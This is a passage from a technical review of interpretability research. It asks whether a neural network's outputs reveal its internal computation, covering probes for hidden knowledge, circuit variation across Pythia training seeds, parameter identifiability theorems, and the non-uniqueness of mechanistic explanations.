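Guda calls P, D and S together the prediction interface. To measure how many directions a part effectively uses, Guda takes the variances $\lambda_i$ along its axes and computes the participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.7.

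Averaged over ten instruction-tuned models, D had a participation ratio of about 4 and S about 10.5 on 224 prompts with one-word answers. Neither ratio increased with the width of the residual stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192 dimensions. The interface is therefore narrow, but how narrow it is depends on the prompts. On 96 story openings, D's ratio rose to 13.6.

It is less clear that the readout makes this region special. Apart from removing P, the procedure for finding D and S depends only on how much prompts differ, and Guda leaves open whether these directions favour competing tokens. The study also does not establish whether a random direction in place of P would give the same ordering. Guda reports that the predicted token's direction is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variation, at 84° to 87°. This needs no special explanation, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions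 typically makes an angle of about 87° with any given 12-dimensional subspace.

#### Immediate and delayed effects

In one experiment, Guda disturbed each part once, about an eighth of the way through the network. Scrambling F changed the next-token distribution by 2.8 nats of KL divergence on average, while interventions on D or S changed it by at most 0.052 nats. F's effect is so large partly because F contains thousands of directions.

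D's effect was small for another reason. The intervention turned D by about 102°, but in the seven models without mixture-of-experts layers, later layers turned it back to within 2° of its original direction before the readout. A large internal change therefore left almost no trace in the output, even though it happened in the region that is supposedly most visible there.

To make such repairs harder, Guda next intervened about 70% of the way through the network and repeated the same rotation at every generated token. Ten instruction-tuned models continued story openings, and Guda recorded the position, counting from 0, of the first token that differed from the normal output.

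| Part rotated | Average first changed token | Changed at the very first token | Different kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.17 | 64.0% | 42.3% |
| S | 5.63 | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| Most variable directions of F | 6.52 | 23.1% | 6.5% |

Rotating D often turned a story into something else, such as writing advice. When S or the most variable part of F was rotated, the output was usually still a story, but with different content. In all ten models, rotating D changed the output sooner than rotating S did.

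The delay has two possible explanations. A disturbance to S at the first token may take several tokens to reach the output. Or, because Guda rotated S again at each token, a change in the output at token 5 could be the immediate effect of the rotation at token 5. Disturbing S at only one token and then letting the model run normally would distinguish between them.

Guda also replaced F at each step with its value from the previous step. In all ten models, every output had changed by token 1. This shows that F matters, but the result is unsurprising because replacing over 99% of a vector's dimensions with old values is a drastic intervention.

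### Does weak alignment hide a direction?

These results don't support Guda's inference that, in general, a model's outputs show only a small part of its computation.

Every intervention on F revealed its importance by changing the output. F is responsible for a change of 2.8 nats, so it can't be invisible in outputs. Weak alignment with the predicted token's unembedding vector is also little evidence about the other tokens' logits. If $W$ has full column rank, changing the normalised final vector in any direction changes at least one logit.

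For earlier layers, alignment with the readout is an even poorer guide. Take a system with two internal numbers whose output is just $x_1$, and which adds $x_2$ to $x_1$ at every step:

$$x_1(t+1) = x_1(t) + x_2(t), \qquad x_2(t+1) = x_2(t), \qquad y(t) = x_1(t)$$

The number $x_2$ has no effect on the current output, but an observer who sees the outputs 3 and then 5 can work out that $x_2$ is 2. The system passes the rank test even though the $x_2$ direction is orthogonal to the readout.

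In a transformer, later layers can turn a direction that is poorly aligned with the readout into one that affects the logits. Attention heads at later positions can also read what earlier layers stored at the current position, so the information may affect a later token. But no later layer reads the final layer's output, so any part of it that the readout discards can't affect any of the model's predictions.

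Coarse metrics can miss changes in a model's internal state. For a given prompt, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" depends on only one direction in the normalised final vector, so changes perpendicular to that direction don't affect it. Comparing whole distributions over more tokens reduces this problem.

The measurements do not support Guda's further prediction that the visible share of a model's internal changes will shrink as models grow. F's participation ratio, which ranged from 33 to 65, did not increase with width any more than D's did. By Guda's measure, the wider models had more unused room, but not demonstrably more hidden computation.

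### Directions that are sensitive but do not carry the prediction

If alignment with the readout is a poor guide, a researcher might instead look for the directions in which a small change affects the output most. Bell tested this idea while studying how to store activations without revealing users' prompts. Bell computed the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to a middle-layer vector on many text samples, then took the 128 directions with the strongest gradients, which are the most *locally* sensitive ones.

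In a swap experiment, Bell replaced only the part of the vector in the 128 sensitive directions, or only the rest, and then ran the remaining layers. Bell concluded that the rest of the vector carries the prediction, not the sensitive directions.

A model's score can be most sensitive to one internal value while a different one makes its answers vary between prompts. Suppose a model computes two internal values, $a$ and $b$, and answers "Mary" when $10a + b - 10$ is positive and "John" when it is negative. On every prompt $a$ is 1, while $b$ is 5 on some prompts and −5 on others. A small change in $a$ moves the score ten times as much as the same change in $b$. But swapping $a$ between two prompts has no effect because $a$ is always 1, while swapping $b$ between a prompt where it is 5 and one where it is −5 reverses both answers.

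Bell also tried deleting one part altogether. The figures below are the median KL divergence from the normal output, in nats.

| Model | Keep only the 128 sensitive directions | Remove those 128 directions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.97 | 5.85 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 3.05 | 0.006 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.29 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.54 | 0.201 |

In the newer models, deleting the most sensitive directions has little effect. A calculation from the local gradients would predict a large one, so this is another case where a linear approximation fails for a large change. Bell suggests that the later layers compensate for the missing part. Vector size also explains some of the contrast with the older models, since the 128 directions removed from Mistral-7B's vector are only about 3% of its 4,096.

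GPT-2 small, the model in which Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit, shows the opposite pattern, as do the two larger GPT-2 models in Bell's comparison. Results about which directions matter may therefore not carry over from GPT-2 to newer models.

The choice of directions is a further problem for the three largest models. Bell estimated them from only 200 text samples. In a check with two separate sets of 200, the 128 directions from one set captured 5–7% of the gradient strength in the other. But Bell used 2,000 samples for TinyLlama, which showed the largest contrast of all.

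If a researcher skips the remaining layers and applies the readout directly to the middle-layer vector, Bell expects removing the 128 directions to look harmless in any model, because most of the vector is still there. The difference between GPT-2 and the newer models appears only when the researcher runs the remaining layers.

### Factual knowledge that answers do not express

A model may also contain information that would be useful for its task but doesn't appear in its answers. Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from recorded activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

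In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) applied this method to factual knowledge in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used roughly 1,700 questions about who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which record label a musician is with, and who wrote a book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model mark every answer right or wrong.

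They measured knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scored higher. They compared four ways of scoring an answer. Three use the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The fourth uses a linear probe on the model's activations after the model has processed the question and the answer.

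One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58, a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Generation probability ranked the right answer higher in three of them, the "True" score in five, and the probe in all eight.

The probe did better than all three output-based scores for every model and every type of question. Its average relative advantage over the best of them was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Also requiring a generation probability below 1% lowered the figure to 7.2%.

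This is good evidence that a model's answers can understate what it has stored, but weaker evidence that the knowledge is hidden from its outputs altogether. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as present when a score computed from the model's internal state outperforms *every* score based on its output probabilities. They tested only three output-based scores, and trained none of them on labelled answers, as they did the probe. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the full next-token distribution. According to Nazir and colleagues, those probabilities can determine the normalised final vector up to a linear transformation, so such a classifier could match any linear probe on that vector. It might not match a probe on an earlier layer, and Gekhman and colleagues used whichever layer worked best.

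The study is also limited to one wording per question and to models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A single marking error can change whether a model counts as knowing an answer perfectly, so such errors affect the 9% and 7.2% figures more than the average gap.

### Features that form before the loss improves

Outputs can also give a misleading picture of progress during training. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, including binary addition and several graph problems. They measured loss, which is low when the model gives the correct next token a high probability. In six tasks, loss barely improved or fell slowly over a wide range of training budgets, then dropped sharply.

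Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes to look for the intermediate values that a standard algorithm would compute, such as the carry in binary addition. With the lowest digit first, 3 + 1 is 11 + 10 = 001. The first column gives 0 and carries 1, the second does the same, and the last digit is the remaining carry. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on networks with random weights.

For addition, multiplication, breadth-first search and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, probes could detect some of these values before the sharp drop in loss. Naidu and colleagues call them quiet features. Their explanation is that these tasks are nearly all-or-nothing, so a model that has learned some carries but not the rest of the procedure still gets most outputs wrong.

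One way to test whether the features matter is to remove each probe's direction from the residual stream. In 16-bit addition, removing the carry direction raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.031, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. In breadth-first search, removing the direction for the queue of vertices waiting to be explored raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.128, compared with 0.005 for a random direction. Removing the feature for the next digit of the first number made no difference in 16-bit addition or multiplication, but it raised the loss to 0.79 in 32-bit addition.

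These ablations don't fully establish that the quiet features were already in use while the loss was flat. The addition results show what a model depends on once its loss is below a billionth and it has already learned to add. A less-trained model may not have used its carries for anything. Many quiet features also became harder for the probes to detect after the loss dropped. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the models may have switched to different representations, but they did not investigate this.

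### Weak signals in a recurrent-depth model

In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) looked for early information in a 30-million-parameter recurrent-depth transformer, which passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before answering. The model learned about an invented world. Each question about this world names a starting entity and a chain of relations to follow, and there are 40 possible answers. Lam-Muir trained one version on symbols and another on English-like sentences.

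Progress on the tasks was very uneven. The sentence version needed 13,055 epochs to master chains of three relations, compared with 70 for the symbol version, but then mastered chains of four in 8. During those 13,055 epochs, it never got more than 3 of 40 four-relation test questions right, and Lam-Muir does not claim that it had already learned to handle four relations.

Lam-Muir then trained probes to predict the correct answer from activations just before the answer position, using only questions the model had not yet answered correctly.

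| | Sentence version | Symbol version |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained model | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Same probe on an untrained model | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Prediction from answer frequencies alone | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Uniform guessing | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In the symbol version, the probe was right about twice as often as either control that used the same data. The sentence result is much less convincing, because the probe's accuracy was less than one percentage point above that of a prediction that ignores the activations. A permutation test gave *p* = 0.013, but some of the shuffled datasets produced higher scores than the real one. The probe's correct predictions for sentences also covered only 16 of the 40 possible answers. So some information about the answer is present early, but Lam-Muir does not claim that the model has already computed the answer or that it uses this information. The results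 also come from one small model architecture and one artificial world.

The obvious next step was to repeat the probe throughout training to see whether the signal grows, but Lam-Muir found that this design could not give a valid answer. The probe uses only questions the model has not yet answered correctly, so questions drop out as the model improves. A falling score might mean only that the easier questions had gone. A fixed set of questions would avoid this problem, but Lam-Muir required at least two questions for each of the 40 answers, and no such set lasted for even two consecutive checkpoints.

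## Can networks with the same outputs compute them differently?

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different activations inside. The simplest example is a deep linear network, which has several layers of weights with no activation function between them. With two layers, the output is

$$y = W_2W_1x$$

and the hidden activations are $h = W_1x$. Now take any invertible matrix $G$, and replace $W_1$ with $GW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2G^{-1}$. The hidden activations become $Gh$, but the output is $W_2G^{-1}GW_1x = W_2W_1x$, exactly as before. This is Kalman's change of coordinates, applied to a layer.

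Suppose network P outputs the sum and the difference of its two inputs. Network Q is P with a matrix $G$ inserted:

$$\text{P:}\quad W_1 = \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\; W_2=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{bmatrix} \qquad G=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix} \qquad \text{Q:}\quad GW_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\; W_2G^{-1}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\1&-2\end{bmatrix}$$

| Input (3, 1) | Network P | Network Q |
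|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Output | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Output with hidden unit 2 set to zero | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

In Q, hidden unit 1 already holds the sum. A circuit for the sum therefore needs both hidden units in P but only unit 1 in Q. Ablating unit 2 reveals this difference, which no amount of data on the intact networks' outputs could show.

### Similarity and noise in linear networks

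*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every way a two-layer linear network with a wide enough hidden layer can reach the lowest possible training error. It then examines how representational similarity, a common way of comparing networks, varies among these solutions. Researchers measure this similarity by taking the dot product of the hidden vectors for each pair of inputs and arranging the results in a matrix.

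In P, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a dot product of 0. In Q, their hidden vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a dot product of 1. So P and Q compute the same function, but the hidden vectors for these two inputs are more similar in Q than in P.

Braun and colleagues proved that the hidden activations of an optimal network can be almost anything. For a task about where items belong in a hierarchy, they found weights that arrange the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant, with no loss of accuracy. The similarity matrix, which contains the dot products between the items' hidden activations, is unique only under a further condition, such as the sum of squared weights being as small as possible. Even then, the activations can be rotated freely, because rotation leaves dot products unchanged.

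Noise in the weights distinguishes some of these solutions from others. Noise in the inputs affects P and Q equally because it passes through the product $W_2W_1$, which is the same for both. If the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and every weight gets the same amount of noise, the extra error grows with the sum of the squared hidden activations and squared second-layer weights. This sum is 2 + 4 = 6 for P and 3 + 6 = 9 for Q. The lowest possible sum is about 5.7, which P reaches if we scale up its hidden activations by 19% and scale down $W_2$ to match.

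In general, the solutions that best resist weight noise all have the same similarity matrix, which depends only on the training data. Resisting input noise or performing well on new data doesn't require a particular similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues suggest that a bias toward robust or small weights could explain why separately trained networks often end up with similar representations. If so, the networks resemble each other because training tends to produce such solutions, not because the task requires them.

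They found similar freedom in a network that classifies handwritten digits using ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. They reshaped its hidden activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. Keeping the labels is easier than keeping the exact outputs, but they also changed the similarities using edits that preserve the outputs exactly. One such edit duplicates a neuron and halves the outgoing weights of both copies, so ablating either copy removes only half of the original neuron's contribution.

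### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every pixel, and researchers can draw each hidden neuron's activation as a picture too.

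One network came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred images by choosing parents from a set of 15, and software then mutated the networks that produced them. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into regular layers. They then used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, to train a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the skull, starting from random weights.

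In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the SGD network, the hidden neurons show irregular patterns, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network encodes a single regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because those pieces interfere with features that should be independent.

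They also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. Changing some weights in the Picbreeder network altered the height of the mouth or made the skull wink. Changing a weight in the SGD network distorted the skull in ways that made no visual sense.

A matrix like $G$ can scramble an orderly layer without changing the output, so the SGD network might be just as orderly in other coordinates. Kumar and colleagues tested this by replotting the activations along their main axes of variation and by moving the weights in random directions, and the contrast between the networks remained. This is a reasonable answer, but "orderly" is still a visual judgement, and they chose the published examples to show each network at its best, though they also released the full set. Picbreeder's users may also have favoured networks that respond well to weight changes, because a network whose mutated offspring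 all produced blobs would have had few descendants.

The experiment is good evidence that networks with the same outputs can respond differently to changes in their weights. Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that large language models are fractured in the same way is much more speculative. They report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-3 may use separate procedures for stationery and birds, but a single procedure that gets one of the numbers wrong would produce the same error.

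### A recurrent network and its feedforward twin

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, constructed two noisy networks of on/off units whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities at one delay, two steps after the input is set. In the recurrent network, the input influences the output through every other unit. The other network is a feedforward chain, where the influence follows a single path. Setting the input and reading the output at this delay therefore provides no evidence about which network is which, however many trials are run.

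The networks differ in integrated information, which measures how much of a system's causal structure is lost when the system is cut into parts. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits and the chain has zero. An experimenter can tell them apart by recording a single interior unit one step after the input. If the sensor errs 10% of the time, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 17 trials when recording one unit, or about four when recording all four.

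He and colleagues proved that every recurrent network has a matching feedforward network of this kind for any delay the experimenter chooses. But the match holds only for that delay, and it may fail under a different recording or intervention.

### Ten training runs of Pythia-160m

Researchers designed the elephants and the feedforward twin, but ordinary training also produces different circuits for the same task. He and colleagues found this in Pythia-160m, a language model with 144 attention heads. Its developers released ten training runs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random choices.

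He and colleagues tested these runs on IOI by patching. They took two prompts that repeat different names and copied the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token from one prompt to the other. The patch succeeded if the model then preferred the answer to the prompt the outputs came from. The success rate is an example of interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which measures how often patching an activation changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. They called a set of heads sufficient if patching it succeeded on more than 90% of 1,000 prompt pairs.

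| Heads in the smallest sufficient set | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 (smallest found) | 1 |

All ten runs reached 91% to 99% accuracy on the task. Patching the best single head succeeded on 99.4% of prompts in one run but 23.6% in another. He and colleagues tested every head and all 10,296 pairs, so the counts of one, two and three heads are exact. The run with five might have a smaller set that their search missed.

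These sets are much smaller than Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit because they include only heads that carry the answer at the last token. GPT-2 small needs three heads on this test, while five models with the same architecture but different seeds need two each.

The circuit can also change within a single training run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Over those steps, the smallest sufficient set of heads they found changed size twelve times, ranging from one to five.

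Some of those twelve changes may be small. If a head's success rate drops from 91% to 89%, it stops being sufficient and the count goes up, even though the model has barely changed. But the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, a real shift in how the heads divide the computation, which the accuracy barely reflected.

Two runs that are both 97% accurate may fail on different prompts and assign different probabilities on every prompt. The Pythia results therefore show that a behavioural score doesn't determine the circuit, which is a weaker claim than the one P and Q illustrate. He and colleagues come closer to identical outputs with 30 small recurrent networks that report whether a sequence has contained an odd number of ones so far. All 30 are 100% accurate, yet the smallest sufficient set of hidden units has two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four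 in one.

### When outputs do fix the weights

Activation functions remove most of the freedom that linear networks have to compute the same outputs in different ways. If we put a ReLU after the hidden layer of P and Q, they no longer give the same outputs. For the input (3, −2), P's hidden activations become (3, 0) and its output is (3, 3), while Q's become (1, 0) and its output is (1, 1).

A few changes to a network's weights and biases don't affect its outputs, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. We can reorder the neurons in a layer. With ReLU, we can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. With tanh, an S-shaped activation function, we can flip the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. These changes relabel or rescale the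 neurons without changing which neurons connect to which.

For some networks, mathematicians have proved that no other changes to the weights preserve the outputs. The weights are then *identifiable* up to these symmetries, meaning that the outputs on all inputs determine everything else about the weights.

#### Tanh networks

If two feedforward tanh networks have the same outputs for all inputs, they have the same number of layers, the same widths and the same weights, up to reordering and sign flips. Fefferman and Markel announced this classic result in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, and Fefferman (1994) treated it fully in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*.

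The theorem assumes that every weight and bias is nonzero and that the biases within a layer differ in absolute value. It also excludes networks where the ratio of a neuron's weights to two neurons in the next layer is a simple fraction. Randomly chosen weights almost always satisfy these conditions. The proof extends the network's inputs to complex numbers, where tanh becomes infinite at evenly spaced points. The points where each layer's neurons become infinite cluster around those of the layer before, and the proof uses this nested pattern to recover the layers and their weights one by one.

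#### ReLU networks

A ReLU network's output is made of linear pieces, and the folds between them show where neurons switch on or off. For example, the output of $y = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-4)$ is zero up to $x = 2$ and then rises with slope 6. The position of the fold gives the ratio of the neuron's bias to its input weight, and the slope gives the product of its input and output weights. The outputs can't distinguish this network from $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$, but the two differ only by the scaling symmetry.

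In deeper networks, the folds from later neurons bend where they cross the folds from earlier ones. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proved that the size of the bend reveals the weight between the two neurons. The theorem holds for all but a vanishingly small set of fully connected ReLU networks, provided that the network computes a different linear function on each side of every fold and that the folds of any two connected neurons cross somewhere.

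Rolnick and Körding also tried this in practice. By querying small networks, they recovered the first-layer weights of networks with up to four layers and most of the second-layer weights of two-layer networks. The method fails if the outputs are noisy.

*Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) considers networks with a single output, at least two neurons in every earlier layer, and layers that never get wider. For every such architecture, it constructs a network whose outputs on a bounded open region of inputs determine its weights, up to reordering and scaling. The comparison includes only non-degenerate networks of the same architecture. The theorem doesn't show that every network with that architecture can be identified this way.

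In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) extended the result to every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. Each of these architectures has a whole region of identifiable weight settings. They also showed that some networks are not identifiable even though removing any neuron would make their function impossible to reproduce.

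Rolnick and Körding describe a simple way this extra freedom can arise. Suppose neuron B is active only on inputs where an earlier neuron A is inactive. A then outputs zero whenever B is active, so a small change to the weight between them has no effect on the network's output. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) estimated how common this kind of hidden freedom is in randomly initialised networks. The probability that a network has none falls towards zero as networks get deeper, but rises towards one as they get wider or have more inputs.

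#### Transformers and partial agreement

These theorems don't cover transformers, whose attention heads bring back some of the linear freedom. A head computes its attention scores from dot products between query and key vectors. Zhao and colleagues show that inserting $G^{-1}$ into the query weights and $G^\top$ into the key weights leaves every dot product unchanged. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) covers grouped-query attention, where several heads share their keys and values. It proves that changes of this kind, and the matching ones for values and outputs, account for all the freedom within each group if the weight matrices have full rank and no two heads compute the same attention scores. These changes alter the vectors inside a head but not what the head attends to or writes to the residual stream, so they can't explain why one Pythia run needs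 one head and another needs three.

The more likely explanation is that the Pythia runs agree only on a particular task. The theorems require exactly equal outputs, either everywhere or throughout an open region of inputs. A faithfulness score is based on a limited set of prompts and usually measures only approximate agreement, so even a perfect score would not meet that condition.

### A shared mechanism across training runs

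Separately trained models may share some structure even when their circuits differ. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for an "algorithmic core", a small set of directions in a model's activations that is sufficient for a task (keeping only those directions preserves performance) and necessary (removing them destroys it). The method looks for directions along which the activations vary a lot and which strongly affect the task's outputs.

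The simplest test used three one-layer transformers trained from different random seeds. Each learned to predict a sequence that moves between four states with fixed probabilities, and each had a three-dimensional core inside its 64-dimensional hidden state. The cores were nearly perpendicular, at 75° to 90° from each other, but after a linear change of coordinates they matched with correlations of about 0.99.

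Schiffman then fitted a matrix to each core that predicts its next value from its current one. The matrices' eigenvalues matched each other and those of the true process. Eigenvalues are useful for comparing the cores because changing coordinates does not affect them. For example, the earlier system with two numbers and their sum has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 whether we track the two numbers or their sum and difference.

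This match is weaker evidence of a shared computation than it appears. The sequence itself moves between states with those probabilities, so any activations that only record the current state in three independent directions should give roughly the same eigenvalues.

In a more informative experiment, three two-layer transformers learned modular addition, adding numbers on a clock with 53 hours. One way to do this is to represent the number $a$ as the angle $2\pi k a/53$, where $k$ is any whole number from 1 to 26, and add the angles. Schiffman's method found such rotations in all three models without assuming them in advance, but the models used different values of $k$. Each model also used more than one rotation, although one would have been enough. When training continued with a penalty on large weights, the models kept adding redundant rotations, and their cores grew from about 15 dimensions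 to about 50.

Schiffman also studied six pretrained language models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. For choosing between verbs like "is" and "are", each model had a one-dimensional core, and flipping the activations along it reversed the model's preference. IOI required cores at two positions, the repeated name and the final token. Cores totalling 6 to 51 dimensions were enough to preserve the behaviour, and flipping the core at either position reversed the predicted name.

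Schiffman fitted a matrix in one model to predict the final-token core from the repeated-name core. The matrix also worked reasonably well in other models once their activations were aligned. On average, it predicted 60% of the change that followed a swap at the repeated name, compared with 77% for a matrix fitted in the model being tested and about 0% when the alignment was shuffled.

This is good evidence that quite different models pass similar information between the same two positions. It doesn't show how each model computes that information, and Schiffman concedes that necessity, sufficiency and control do not fully describe a mechanism.

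The shared cores are also compatible with the different head counts in Pythia. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so one head that writes (5, 0) has the same effect on later layers as five heads that each write (1, 0). The two circuits differ in size, but a core extracted from the residual stream would be the same for both.

### When is a different circuit a different algorithm?

We can reasonably treat two circuits as implementations of the same algorithm if we can translate the intermediate values of one network into those of the other, so that changing a value in one has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the other. Reordering neurons, rescaling them or splitting a computation between five heads produces circuits that pass this test.

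Whether two networks use the same algorithm can depend on what counts as a step. If the whole hidden layer is one step, P and Q use the same algorithm, because $G$ translates between them. If each hidden unit is a step, their algorithms differ, because P computes $x_1 - x_2$ directly, while Q computes the sum and then subtracts $2x_2$. Two modular-addition networks with different values of $k$ both add angles, but their algorithms differ if the description specifies which angles.

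For a clearer difference, suppose two networks determine whether the number of ones among four bits $a, b, c, d$ is odd. The first computes this for $a,b$, then for $a,b,c$, and then for all four bits. The second computes it separately for $a,b$ and $c,d$, then combines the results. The networks agree on all 16 inputs, but only the second has an intermediate value that depends on $c$ and $d$ alone. Flipping that value reverses the network's answer whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

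The number of sufficient heads in the Pythia runs doesn't show whether the runs use different algorithms. A run with one sufficient head and a run with five could both discard the name that occurs twice. Evidence for different algorithms would have to come from a prompt on which those algorithms give different answers. For example, a model might discard whichever name comes just before "gave". On the standard prompt, this rule and discarding the duplicate both give "Mary". But if the prompt instead continues "Mary said hello and John gave a drink to", both names occur twice, so discarding duplicates leaves no answer, while the other rule still gives "Mary".

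The translation between two networks also has to be reasonably simple. If it can be arbitrarily complicated, it can do the computation itself, and then almost any two networks with the same outputs would count as using the same algorithm.

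## Can one network's outputs fit several explanations?

More than one explanation can fit a single network, even when every weight is known. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability guarantee a unique explanation of a given behaviour. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets those standards.

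A full explanation has to specify both an algorithm and where in the network each step happens. Researchers look for these in either order:

- **Where, then what.** They find a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs, then work out what each part computes.
- **What, then where.** They choose an algorithm, then search for neurons that hold its intermediate values. The usual test is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

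Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate by choosing a threshold above which its activation counts as 1. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations that matched the activations on every input, for a total of about 45,500. For the other strategy, they tested only two algorithms and found 159 mappings onto the network's neurons that were both perfect (an IIA of 1) and minimal (not already covered by a broader mapping). Each algorithm had some of these mappings.

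### Two readings of the same neurons

Méloux and colleagues also list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network of the same size. The circuit has two neurons in each hidden layer, which we can call 1a, 1b, 2a and 2b. In two of the interpretations, 1a is NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and 1b is NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0), but these two interpretations differ in everything after the first layer.

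| Inputs | 1a | 1b | Reading 1: 2a, 2b | Output = NOT 2a | Reading 2: 2a, 2b | Output = 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

In reading 1, neuron 2a detects that the inputs are equal, the output reverses this, and 2b is irrelevant. In reading 2, neuron 2b computes XOR, the output copies it, and 2a is irrelevant.

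Both readings fit the same activations because activations are continuous, and the two readings use different thresholds to convert them to 0 or 1. Neuron 2a is most active when both inputs are 1, less active when both are 0, and least active when they differ. Under Reading 1, the threshold is 0.151, so the middle level counts as 1. Under Reading 2, it is 0.397, so the middle level counts as 0. The same happens in neuron 2b, where the thresholds are 0.777 and 0.987.

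The readings make different predictions about an intervention. Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) but copy in 2a's activation from the run on (1, 1). Under reading 1, the output should change to 0, and under reading 2, it should stay at 1. The test that both readings passed uses only activations from ordinary runs, so it can't distinguish them.

### What counts as a rival?

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations of the same behaviour, at the same level of simplification, incompatible if they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition is broad, and many of the explanations that meet it do not conflict in any interesting way.

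Some explanations that fit the same outputs differ only in parts that have no effect. If a circuit computes XOR perfectly, adding a neuron that doesn't affect the output gives another circuit that also computes it perfectly, but the two would hardly count as competing explanations.

Other explanations differ only in notation. In the network with the 24 interpretations, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR and found perfect mappings for four of them. One formula is "not both, and at least one", and another is "not (both or neither)". The two are logically equivalent step by step, and their mappings use the same neurons. A neuron that computes OR under one formula computes NOR under the other, with the labels 0 and 1 swapped.

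Two claims that different circuits are *sufficient* can also both be true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal version of Wang and colleagues' toy case with twin circuits. In it, a network copies its input $X$ to two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The circuit containing only $A$ and the circuit containing only $B$ are each sufficient. The two explanations conflict only when a researcher claims that one of these is the circuit the intact network uses.

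The XOR network therefore has fewer than 45,500 rival explanations. But the two readings above do differ on which neuron determines the output, and perfect outputs do not show which reading is correct.

### Larger networks and more tasks

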